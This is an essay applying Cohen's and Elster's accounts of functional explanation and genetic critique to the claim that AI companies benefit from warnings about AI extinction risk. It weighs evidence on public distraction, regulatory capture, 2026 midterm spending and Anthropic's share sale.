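G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He used it to resolve an apparent contradiction in Marx, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) sets out. Marx held that the level of technology explains the economic system. But he also wrote that capitalists can't exist without constantly revolutionising technology, which seems to mean that the economic system explains technology. Cohen's solution was that capitalism exists because it develops technology, and would disappear if it stopped doing so. Marxists can likewise say that laws and beliefs exist because they stabilise the economic system.

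Such explanations seem to run backwards, since effects come after their causes. Cohen avoided this by citing something that is already true beforehand, namely that a thing would have a certain effect if it occurred. He called a generalisation of this kind a consequence law:

*If it is the case that E would bring about F, then E occurs.*

In symbols, this is (E → F) → E. For example, hollow bones would make it easier for birds to fly, so birds have hollow bones. A critic of AI safety might propose that if warnings of catastrophe would strengthen AI companies, then people issue such warnings.

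Cohen thought we can know such a law is true before we know how it works. We can say that a vase broke because someone dropped it without being able to explain the physics. Similarly, a naturalist before Darwin could see that many species were well adapted to their surroundings, and had good evidence from this that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly. Darwin later supplied the mechanism, though he had no theory of genetics. Cohen called an account of the mechanism an "elaboration". He agreed that every functional explanation needs one, but thought we could accept the explanation before we had it.

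Until then, the evidence has to come from parallel cases. A critic of AI safety could compare industries and see whether companies warn about dangers when doing so is profitable. Tobacco companies, which stood to lose customers, denied for decades that smoking causes cancer. Cybersecurity companies constantly warn about hackers and sell protection against them. Both cases fit the law, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that executives work out what is profitable and do it. It is also hard to think of another industry whose leaders say their own product might kill everyone, so the critic has far fewer close comparisons than the naturalist, who had thousands of species.

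More usefully, Cohen suggested that thinkers may produce ideas fairly independently of social pressure, and that a filter then favours the ideas that suit the existing order. One of Alexander's main arguments against the critics is that people feared AI before there were any large AI companies. That doesn't matter if ideas are filtered in this way, but the critics would have to identify the filter.

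### Elster's five conditions

Jon Elster thought that critics had to find the mechanism before they could claim a functional explanation. Like Cohen, he was an analytical Marxist, one of a group who restated Marx's ideas using modern logic and economics. His 1982 reply to Cohen distinguishes three views, according to the blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012). The weak view is that an institution often benefits a dominant group in ways that nobody intended and that the group doesn't trace to the institution. Hardly anyone would dispute this. The main view is that these benefits explain why the institution exists, and the strong view is that every institution has such a function. A critic who starts with "the warnings help AI companies" and concludes "that is why we hear them" has moved from the weak view to the main one.

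Elster had already listed what the main view requires in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The function Y for a group Z explains a behaviour X only if all of these are true:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits Z.
3. The people who do X don't intend Y.
4. The members of Z don't recognise Y, or at least don't recognise that X causes it.
5. Y maintains X through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

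Suppose a critic claims that public warnings about AI persist because they bring in extra investment that benefits the owners of AI companies. The critic must show that the warnings do bring in this investment, that the people who give them aren't trying to raise money, and that the owners don't know the warnings raise it. The critic must also show that the investment leads the owners to do something that produces more warnings, such as hiring more researchers, some of whom become alarmed by what they see and say so.

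That loop is quite plausible and would satisfy all five conditions. But it would not discredit the researchers, who would be warning people because of what they had seen.

Elster included the fourth condition, that the owners don't recognise how the warnings benefit them, to separate functional explanations from intentional ones. Once the owners realise that warnings bring in money and start to encourage them, their plan explains the warnings. Cohen was less strict and accepted a purpose as one kind of elaboration. A critic would surely be pleased to find that the owners knew, and needn't care much which label is right, but a plan and an unplanned loop require different evidence.

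Elster also objected that a consequence law can hold without explaining anything. As AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* summarises the point, a third factor may be responsible. Suppose that warnings become more common whenever they would help companies raise money. A sudden advance in AI could cause both the increase in warnings and their usefulness to companies. It would frighten researchers into giving more warnings, and it would make investors readier to believe that the technology is powerful, so the warnings would raise more money. Cohen's law would hold, but the researchers would have given the same warnings even if doing so raised no money.

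Elster also complained that Marxists could make a functional explanation fit anything. In his example, given in the University of Wisconsin–Madison notes, a Marxist can say that a government's action serves individual capitalists, that it serves the capitalist class by restraining individuals, or that it serves capital itself by making the government look independent of the class. Critics of AI safety could easily do something similar. They could say that warnings about AI serve the companies if they raise share prices, protect business in general from a disaster if they lead to rules that cut the companies' profits, and make the industry look responsible if they lead to nothing. To avoid this, a critic has to name the group and the benefit before looking at what happened.

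Cohen conceded that Marxists hadn't yet produced good elaborations. Alan Ryan writes in *Can Marxism be rescued?* (London Review of Books) that Cohen later came to agree with Elster that explanations of this kind are indefensible. Schwartz (1993) is more hopeful and argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms defends functional explanation better than Cohen's laws do. That seems right, because tracing a working mechanism from the benefit back to the behaviour also answers the worry about a third factor.

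### A case where the mechanism exists

Elster accepted that competition between firms can provide such a mechanism. Imagine 100 bakeries, 50 of which clean their ovens every night because their founders learned the trade that way. Clean ovens use less fuel, but nobody has noticed. Each year 2 percent of the bakeries with clean ovens go bankrupt, compared with 20 percent of the others. After ten years, about 41 of the bakeries with clean ovens and 5 of the others are left, so the share that clean nightly has risen from half to almost nine-tenths.

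This meets all of Elster's conditions. Cleaning saves fuel, which benefits the owners, although the bakers don't intend the saving and the owners don't know about it. The saving keeps those bakeries open, so the cleaning continues.

However, competition explains only why most of the surviving bakeries clean their ovens. Any particular baker does it because somebody taught her to. Similarly, a filter might explain why fear of AI is common inside a company, even if each employee has the fear because of an argument she found convincing or an experiment she ran. Critics therefore need to say whether they are explaining why individuals believe in the danger or why so many believers end up in one place.

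In *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), the philosopher Michael Rosen doubts that theories of ideology can supply a mechanism like this. These theories say that false beliefs keep the ruled obedient when they could free themselves, but Rosen objects that they don't show how a society comes to produce the beliefs its rulers need. Markets close unprofitable bakeries all the time, but it is hard to name many societies that died out because their members held inconvenient beliefs.

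There may also be less to explain than these theorists suppose. Buchanan and Levinson discuss Joseph Heath's argument that workers may put up with oppression because revolt is dangerous for each of them and its success hardly depends on any one person. An AI researcher who thinks her company should stop could be in the same position. If she resigns, she loses her salary and the company replaces her, so she may stay without being deluded. Buchanan and Levinson point out that an ideology can also stop people from considering collective action. But that doesn't describe the AI industry very well, since Amodei has publicly proposed that companies slow down together.

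Roberts is harsher than Rosen and dismisses as "worthless" the standard account, on which ideology exists because it benefits the ruling class. He also criticises those who attacked it before him, Rosen included, because they offered no alternative to people who want to free themselves. Roberts prefers the tradition of Antonio Gramsci and Louis Althusser, who studied how institutions and their norms shape what people do. A researcher in that tradition might look at the tests and risk reports that AI companies produce before releasing a model, and ask whether writing them makes staff feel that release is the normal outcome. This could be worth knowing, but it wouldn't show that the staff are wrong about the danger, because the effect doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief.

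### Candidate mechanisms for AI safety

Critics have mentioned or implied several ways the benefits of AI safety could keep it going. Each would leave evidence that an investigator could look for.

| Mechanism | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate marketing | Company records show that managers approved warnings because they expected more sales or investment | The records show that managers expected to lose money by the warnings and allowed them anyway |
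| Selective funding | Funders who profit from AI favour work that helps the industry, and their profits pay for more of it | Funders with no stake in AI choose the same work, and it continues when the industry's money stops |
| Hiring and promotion | Staff whose views suit the company rise faster than equally able colleagues, and the company grows and hires more people like them as a result | Careers don't depend on these views, and similar researchers outside the company share them |
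| Media selection | Outlets that rely on AI companies for advertising or interviews publish more extinction stories because of it | Independent outlets publish just as many |
| Access to government | Warnings win companies influence over policy, and companies that lose this influence warn less | Companies keep warning just as much when it costs them influence |

The claim that AI companies issue safety warnings as deliberate marketing is an intentional explanation, not a functional one. In his comments on the Wisconsin notes, Erik Olin Wright says that an intentional explanation cites the effects people anticipate, while a functional explanation cites the effects that actually occur. So the marketing claim could be true even if the warnings drive customers away, as long as managers believed the warnings would attract them. Showing that the warnings raise money would not prove the claim, because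 managers might have had other reasons for issuing them.

In a mixed case, a company could employ people who sincerely fear AI but let them speak publicly only when it suits the company. The managers' plans would then explain why the public hears the warnings, and the employees' own reasons would explain why they believe them. Seymour may have this case in mind when he asks why a senior employee would make an approved statement about extinction.

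Selective funding could create a feedback loop that nobody planned. Suppose a foundation owns shares in an AI company and pays for research on making models more reliable. Reliable models are easier to sell, so the shares rise and the foundation has more money to give to the same researchers. This would explain why reliability research grows, but not necessarily why fear of extinction from AI spreads, because someone who thinks that fear is absurd could do the same research.

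The claim that funding sustains concern about AI safety is hard to refute, because funding rarely stops while everything else stays the same. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety lost a large funder. But OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month, and many people began to worry about AI for the first time. So even if concern about AI grew after the collapse, that wouldn't prove that the money never mattered.

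Hiring and promotion are the closest parallel to the bakeries. Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. If people who think the work should stop tend to leave, the typical view inside a company will shift towards "AI is dangerous, and we should be the ones to build it", even if nobody changes their mind. This filter alone would not be a functional explanation. If people leave because they feel guilty, they would do so whether or not their departure helped the company. The benefit to the company explains the view's spread only if it helps cause it. For example, the remaining employees might work harder for a cause they believe in, so the company does better than its rivals and can hire more people who think as they do.

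Editors who notice that frightening stories attract readers will publish more of them, but then the stories persist because they benefit news companies. Someone who explains fear of AI by its benefit to AI companies needs a feedback loop that passes through those companies, such as reporters repeating executives' warnings to keep getting interviews. Stories about a chatbot that harmed a child probably attract readers too, and AI companies have little reason to want more of those.

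Officials would want to talk to the leading AI companies even without warnings about AI's dangers, because those companies have the most advanced models and know the most about them. To tell whether warnings increase access to government, an investigator would need to compare companies that are similar in size and technology but differ in how much they warn. Even if the companies that warn more get more meetings, the warnings may simply have persuaded officials that there is something to discuss. The critic's explanation also requires the resulting influence to lead to more warnings.

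Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, and alongside good reasons for the belief. The most direct test for any of them is whether people would keep giving the same warnings if the benefit disappeared and the evidence about AI stayed the same. If they would, the benefit isn't what sustains the warnings.

### Objecting to the effects alone

A critic can avoid all these difficulties by not offering an explanation. Exhaust fumes damage the lungs, which is a good reason to object to cars even though it doesn't explain why people drive. A critic could likewise argue that warnings about AI concentrate power in a few companies, without explaining why people give them. This would still be functional critique in Geuss's sense, which doesn't require an explanation.

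A critic who drops the functional explanation also gives up some practical advice. If warnings about AI persist because they bring in investment, cutting off the investment should reduce them. If they persist because researchers keep finding alarming behaviour in their models, cutting it off won't reduce them, and anyone who wants fewer warnings will have to make the models safer or show that the researchers have misunderstood that behaviour.

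The critic also has to say what people should do about a warning that is true but has harmful effects. Suppose a hotel's fire alarm goes off and thieves rob the empty rooms. The alarm helped the thieves, but if there is a fire, the guests were right to leave. The hotel should keep the alarm and put better locks on the doors. Likewise, someone who thinks warnings about AI help large companies could look for ways to limit those companies' power that would still make sense if the warnings are correct.

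Morris thinks purely functional critique breeds cynicism. If he is right, readers may become cynical about the critics too, since socialist magazines also need to sell subscriptions. Hans-Herbert Kögler observes that Morris himself traces functional critique to the frustrations of the petty bourgeoisie, and objects that this history doesn't show whether the functional critics are right.

Finally, a critic who objects only to the effects of AI safety must still prove that those effects occur. For example, a critic who says that warnings about extinction distract the public needs evidence that people who hear them care less about AI's present harms than they otherwise would. Showing that people talk about extinction while AI does harm isn't enough.

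## Who gains from warnings about AI, and does the gain sustain them?

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, helps companies shape regulation, and helps them raise money. The first claim is the easiest to test, because it predicts how people will answer a survey. The other two are harder to test, and much of the evidence for them concerns the industry's power in general, which companies might have without any warnings.

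### Do the warnings distract the public?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

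The headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't reliably lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants thought AI was more likely to cause. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines even rated AI's capacity for present harm slightly higher.

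One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that experiment, so one or two would probably have looked significant by chance. Once they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). When they recruited 4,800 more people, the effect disappeared. All of the new participants were American, whereas half of those in the second experiment were British, so it remains possible that British readers are easier to distract.

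A bigger limitation is that participants could rate two dangers nine out of ten each without choosing between them, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Participants also read five headlines once, while people who followed the news in September 2026 heard about extinction for weeks. The experiments are good evidence that worrying about one danger doesn't automatically reduce a person's worry about another. They don't test what editors, foundations and governments do, which Freire and colleagues also regard as an open question.

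### Do they distract governments?

Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional version of the claim, in which critics say that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and draws the attention of companies and legislators to future dangers. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms.

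Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, increased almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, just as the warnings were becoming common. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers. Elster worried about this kind of third factor. And if the warnings did bring in some of the money, companies could have spent part of it on fixing present problems.

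The evidence that warnings about catastrophe distract policymakers from AI's present harms is mixed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. If the warnings had distracted him, he would have done the opposite. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers, and only one with subjects such as democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That explanation is reasonable, but people who wanted to discuss discrimination still had only one roundtable in which to do so.

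Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, cleaning racist material out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but nearly useless against a model that escapes control. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, and they picked their examples instead of counting systematically. A better test would count the hearings, regulators' staff and research grants devoted to present harms before and after 2023, and compare countries where politicians talked a lot about extinction with countries where they didn't.

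### Who captures AI regulation?

A government that pays attention to AI may still write rules that suit the industry. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, compares AI safety to the story of the bootleggers and Baptists. Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the laws sent them customers. On this account, people who fear AI are the Baptists, and their sincerity gives moral cover to established companies that want to keep competitors out. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues from the left that governments' interest in existential risk strengthened their ties to the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and industry-led.

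Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that safety rules are especially open to capture by the companies they regulate. The technology is complicated and a few companies control most of it, so regulators may have to rely on those companies' experts. The rules can also hurt smaller firms. If every new model had to pass a $5 million safety test, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on the test, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

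But that alone isn't capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as policy that harms the public interest and results from the industry's influence. A rule can keep small firms out of a business and still serve the public, as aircraft safety rules do. Whether requiring the $5 million test harms the public depends on whether the models are dangerous and whether the test would detect it, so a critic who calls the rule captured has to answer those technical questions.

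In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none at all. Experts discussed companies using policy against their competitors in only three interviews, and in two of those the expert doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies weren't yet making enough money to need protection, and another that the cost of training a model already kept newcomers out. The first reason no longer holds, so the interviews are not a guide to what companies want now.

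In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda. Their examples included warnings about losing a race with China and claims that regulation holds back innovation. Some executives who opposed regulation also told officials that real engineers knew there was nothing to fear. If lobbyists can persuade officials by reassuring them, the industry doesn't depend on warnings about AI to influence policy.

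Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some people who make the accusation, because investors and companies that oppose regulation have accused their rivals of capture. Making that accusation can serve their interests, just as warning about AI can serve the interests of those who do it.

### The arguments that companies use

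Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum and 75 from Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to ignoring existing law. In 49 of the articles they also found arguments that served to justify capture, which they grouped into 11 narratives. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 percent of all articles) and that it is red tape (15 percent), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

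Extinction risk isn't among the 11 narratives. Its absence is more informative than it would be in a random set of articles, because 26 of the Reuters reports date from the months around the British summit, when politicians were discussing that risk. If companies had been citing it to get friendlier rules, reporters would have had many chances to notice.

The counts are fairly uncertain. Two people read each article separately, and at first they identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common in 35. They settled the disagreements by discussion, so another pair of readers could have produced different totals. The narrative's absence doesn't depend on those totals, but it does depend on what the readers thought to write down. They might have counted a warning of extinction under a mechanism that Birhane and colleagues call "hyping technologies".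 A warning could also draw attention away from regulation without anyone citing it as a reason against regulation. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about which narratives caused which policies.

Their results agree with *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025), an explicitly anti-capitalist critique which argues that documents such as the European Union's AI Act put economic growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. If the critique is right, the ideology that serves AI companies best is ordinary faith in markets, which long predates worries about rogue AI.

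Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This is a better target for criticism than the warnings. Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are a good example. When California was considering its bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, Anthropic described the science of evaluations as young and called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A company can sincerely want better tests and still benefit from a delay in legislation. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to protect people, and both have posts at a Berkeley centre that does AI safety research.

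They would need a case where this argument changed the outcome. The California bill isn't a clear example. Newsom vetoed it, saying that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it did not address the dangers of smaller models. By then, Anthropic had decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

### What the industry paid for in the midterms

AI companies and their investors spent money on the American midterm elections of November 2026 to get the policies they wanted. Much of it went through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were trying to block state AI rules and punish legislators who supported those rules.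 Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, found that the other side was spending on state races too.

The two largest networks were Leading the Future, which opposed state regulation, and Public First, which supported AI safeguards. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked their spending for The Intercept. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had written a state law about disasters that the most advanced AI models might cause. Both totals combine the two networks' spending, so they don't show which one spent more.

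This counts against the view that fear of catastrophe serves the whole industry. Leading the Future got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in OpenAI, who would be unlikely to oppose a politician whose main issue benefited them financially. A critic can reply that the warnings serve only some companies. Anthropic, which warns about AI more insistently than most of its rivals, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First's political organisation.

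A company might support regulation because it sincerely fears AI or because it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more than itself. Anthropic's donation fits both explanations, but the particular rules it supports can help distinguish them. If Anthropic supports a requirement that its rivals already meet and that it would have to spend a lot to meet, self-interest is a poor explanation. If it supports only what it already does, self-interest could also explain the donation. Voters can't always see who is paying. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware.

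Bores lost the primary in June, but said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." By late October, according to Sledge, the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost in November. Public First called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though the president's party usually does badly in midterms, whatever its candidates think about AI.

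If warnings about AI contributed to the backlash, they did the industry some harm, as Merchant suspected they might. But the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried more about bias and jobs than about extinction, so voters might have turned against AI companies without hearing any warnings about extinction.

### What Anthropic's share sale proves

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after its researcher Hubinger warned of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, in what the Associated Press called the largest initial public offering on record. The share price rose 17 percent on the first day, fell below $83 within a week, and by 4 December was about 45 percent above the $83 offering price.

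A company can warn that its industry might kill everyone and still raise a fortune. This seriously weakens the argument that the warnings must be sincere because they would scare investors away. But it doesn't show that the warnings attracted investors. Tobacco companies also find investors even though their cigarettes carry health warnings, which no one thinks are the reason people buy them.

An investor could even believe Hubinger's estimate and ignore it. If AI kills everyone, government bonds will be worthless too, so the risk of extinction is no reason to prefer bonds to Anthropic. The investor need only consider how much the shares will be worth if people survive. Lesser disasters do matter, because a lawsuit or a ban could ruin Anthropic and leave other investments unharmed.

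Seymour's sales-pitch thesis needs evidence that warnings raise the share price, which the share sale makes it possible to look for. Suppose a prominent researcher issues a warning and Anthropic's shares rise by 3 percent that day, while those of similar companies rise by 1 percent. The warning might account for the extra two percentage points. One day would prove little, but the same pattern over twenty warnings would be hard to dismiss. The best tests would be warnings that come without news about the technology, such as a resignation like Coxon's. When a company announces a dangerous new ability in its own model, its shares may rise because investors value the ability, whatever they make of the warning.

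### Could the money come back as more warnings?

Even if warnings raise money, the gain sustains them only if the money leads to more warnings. Some of the mechanisms critics have suggested meet this condition more plausibly than others.

Access to government is one of the weaker candidates for a gain that sustains the warnings. AI companies have a great deal of influence, but Wei et al. and Birhane et al. mostly describe them winning it by talking about innovation, competition and China. If the companies can win influence that way, they don't need to keep issuing warnings to maintain it.

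The press relies heavily on the industry. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67 percent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 percent from civil society groups. Executives could use this imbalance to spread fear or reassurance with equal ease, so it doesn't explain why the public hears so many warnings.

Deliberate marketing remains possible, but no one has produced the company records that would confirm it.

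Funding is a stronger candidate. An expert Wei and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies can fund people who already sincerely hold views that suit the industry, instead of paying anyone to change their views. Over time, the people they fund will have more students and publish more papers than equally sincere colleagues who disagree.

The share sale could make this much more important. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If much of this money goes to AI safety research, Anthropic's success will fund people whose job is to look for dangers in AI, and some of them will find dangers and warn the public.

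In that case money would sustain the warnings, but Anthropic could have earned that money by selling a system that writes good code. The critics' functional explanation also requires the warnings to help Anthropic earn the money, which they might do through recruitment. If talented researchers who fear AI prefer to work at a company that shares their fear, the warnings help Anthropic hire them. These researchers help build better models, and the profits eventually pay for more research into the dangers. This meets most of Elster's conditions, but Anthropic's managers have probably noticed that the company's reputation attracts staff, in which case Elster would call part of the explanation intentional.

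Each step is plausible and checkable. Anthropic's recruits could say whether they had better offers elsewhere and whether they would have joined a company that never mentioned extinction. The donors' records will eventually show which researchers got money. The most revealing cases will be grantees who conclude that the danger is exaggerated, or that Anthropic should stop training its models. If they lose their grants while equally good researchers who reach neither conclusion keep theirs, the funding favours the view that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should build it.

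## Would believers in AI risk keep the belief if they knew its origins?

If grants funded by fortunes made in AI favour researchers who think AI is dangerous, some people will hold that view partly because of who paid for their training. A genetic critic would tell them so and expect them to reconsider. Some of them will have known about the money all along. Whether any of them should reconsider depends on how the money affected their reasoning.

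### The genetic fallacy

The ancient Greek poet Xenophanes remarked that if cattle and lions could paint, they would paint gods that looked like cattle and lions. Most people feel that this undermines the Greek belief in gods with human bodies. But as Srinivasan points out in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), the gods might still look like people. It would be the genetic fallacy to conclude from the belief's origin alone that they don't.

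The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in 1934. Four years later, Hans Reichenbach insisted that how someone discovers a theory is a separate question from how they justify it. One reason was apparently that the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his. He wrote his book in Istanbul, where he had fled after they came to power.

Some facts about origins do matter, however. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, says the genetic fallacy is reasoning from irrelevant facts about origins, and notes that some practices claim authority because of how they arose. Catholic clergy trace their spiritual authority back to the Apostles through an unbroken line of bishops, so a historian who found a break in the line would undermine that claim. The statement "most experts think AI could kill everyone" is open to a similar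 objection, because its authority depends on how the experts formed their opinion. If an institute hired only people who already agreed, a poll of its staff would tell us little. By contrast, I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on anything about Good, so investigating him can't weaken it.

A good origin is usually stronger evidence that a belief is true than a bad origin is that it is false. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002), someone believes that the cat is on the mat because she has looked at it in daylight from a few feet away, which is an excellent reason. If she had consulted a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers questions at random, her belief would have no support, but it would still be right about half the time. To show from its origin that a belief is probably false, a critic must show that it came from what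 Klement calls an anti-reliable process, one that produces more false beliefs than true ones. Klement's example is a teenager who believes the opposite of whatever her parents believe. Money and friendship can easily make a researcher's judgement unreliable, but it would be much harder to show that they make it anti-reliable.

### Beliefs that people could acquire only under coercion

Geuss makes an exception to the fallacy for beliefs that depend on ignorance of their origins, and Habermas has a more general version of it. *Ideal Speech*, a London Review of Books review of Geuss's book, quotes his summary of Habermas's view, which is that everyone would find a belief "reflectively unacceptable" if people could have acquired it only under coercion.

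Habermas argued that anyone who tries to convince another person anticipates an "ideal speech situation" in which people talk freely and only the better argument counts. He concluded that everyone who speaks has already accepted a standard that coerced beliefs fail. Geuss found it hard to attribute this commitment to pre-dynastic Egyptians or ninth-century French serfs. His objection matters less for AI researchers, who belong to a scientific culture where people already expect to settle disagreements by argument.

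The word "only" makes the test very strict. If guards beat a prisoner until he accepts that the Earth is round, he has acquired the belief under coercion, but he could have got it from an atlas. In 1951, long before there was an AI industry, Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. People can come to fear AI without the industry's money, so the test doesn't discredit the belief in general. A critic has to apply it to particular people and ask whether they would have come to the belief in their own circumstances if nobody had distorted their judgement.

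The *London Review of Books* reviewer thinks genetic critique rarely succeeds even then, and suggests Nietzsche's attack on Christianity as a possible exception. Nietzsche traced Christian morality to hatred, envy and resentment, motives that Christians themselves condemn. A critic of AI safety would need to show that the belief in AI risk has an origin that AI safety researchers would themselves condemn.

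For any particular believer, the critic must:

1. identify how she came to hold the belief;
2. show that the belief still depends on that origin;
3. show that her own standards condemn the origin;
4. show that she would give the belief up if she learned of it.

Bianchin adds that the belief is ideological only if its distortion comes from causes that society has shaped. Someone who fears AI only because she was born anxious may be irrational, but on this view her fear isn't ideological.

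### A researcher on a fellowship

Imagine Anna, a physics graduate with no opinion about AI, wins a paid three-month fellowship in AI safety. The donor who funds it got rich from shares in an AI company. The organisers choose the reading, Anna makes friends with the other fellows, and an organiser recommends her for a job. A year later she earns her living in the field and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill everyone.

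If she held the belief before she drew a salary, the salary didn't cause it. The hope of a job might have, or the reading, or the friends, and the salary may now discourage her from reconsidering. The organisers could measure the programme's effect by choosing fellows by lottery. Suppose 200 qualified people apply for 100 places, and a year later 60 of the fellows and 30 of the rejected applicants think AI could kill everyone. If the programme put nobody off the idea, about 30 fellows believe it because of the programme, and the other 30 would have believed it anyway.

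This still wouldn't tell the critic whether arguments or pressure had changed the fellows' minds. A third group could receive the reading list without the money, the friends or the prospect of a job. If about 60% of them also came to believe in the danger, the reading alone would be enough to explain the result. The critic would then have to argue that the reading was misleading, which is an epistemic criticism.

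Even if Anna would never have worried about AI without the fellowship, her belief may not depend on it now. Most people learn Pythagoras' theorem from a paid teacher, and few would have discovered it alone. Once they can follow the proof, it doesn't matter that the teacher was paid. The same is true of any argument or experiment that Anna can now check for herself. Her figure of 20 percent is harder to check, and her only reason for choosing it over 2 percent may be that people she respects give similar figures. If she respects them mainly because the fellowship taught her to, her figure does depend on the fellowship.

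Her own standards probably don't condemn the stipend, since many scientists learned their subject on somebody's grant. She would object if the organisers had left out the best counterarguments, or had recommended only the fellows who agreed with them. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* quotes Geuss as writing that critical theories make people aware of "hidden coercion". Paying her to read isn't coercion, but a fear of losing her friends and her job if she voices a doubt comes closer. A critic could look for this pressure by finding the fellows who finished the programme unconvinced and asking what happened to them.

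Suppose Anna learns that the organisers dropped the best objections from the reading list because too many fellows had found them convincing, and that the people she respects took their figures from one another. By her own standards, she should stop saying 20 percent and read what the organisers left out. She has no reason yet to say that the chance is zero, or to discard the experiments she has checked. So the test has a good chance of discrediting a borrowed estimate, but is much less likely to discredit everything Anna believes about AI.

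The test should also apply to an engineer who owns shares in an AI company and dismisses the danger without reading the arguments, and he might do worse on it than Anna.

### "That is not why I believe it"

Anna may accept the whole story about the fellowship but deny that it explains her belief. Srinivasan considers a critic who says she is a feminist only because of a leftist education, and that a different education would have given her different views. She replies that she has reflected on women's experiences, including her own, with the help of feminist theory, and doesn't simply believe what her teachers told her. Anna can likewise say that she reads experiments and thinks about them, rather than believing whatever a fellowship teaches.

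The critic will answer that Anna is assuming what she has to prove, because her method is good only if the fellowship taught her to read the experiments correctly. But if he describes her method as "believing what the funders wanted", he is assuming that her reasons are bad. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to choose between such descriptions. Each side's description depends on what it already thinks about the disputed belief, so Anna and her critic will have to discuss AI itself.

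The critic's beliefs also have contingent origins. If he had made different friends at university, he might have worked for Anthropic. If such an origin is enough to discredit Anna's belief, it also discredits his belief that origins matter so much. Srinivasan notes that people who recently studied philosophy at Oxford are much more likely to accept one principle critics could use, that knowledge requires a method that couldn't easily have led to error.

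Buchanan and Levinson worry about this problem for ideology critique in general, since critics live in the society whose ideology they claim to see through. They suggest studying people who did see through their society's ideology, such as the first British abolitionists, who rejected slavery when racist ideas were everywhere. These cases show that such insight is possible, but not whether a particular critic of AI safety has it.

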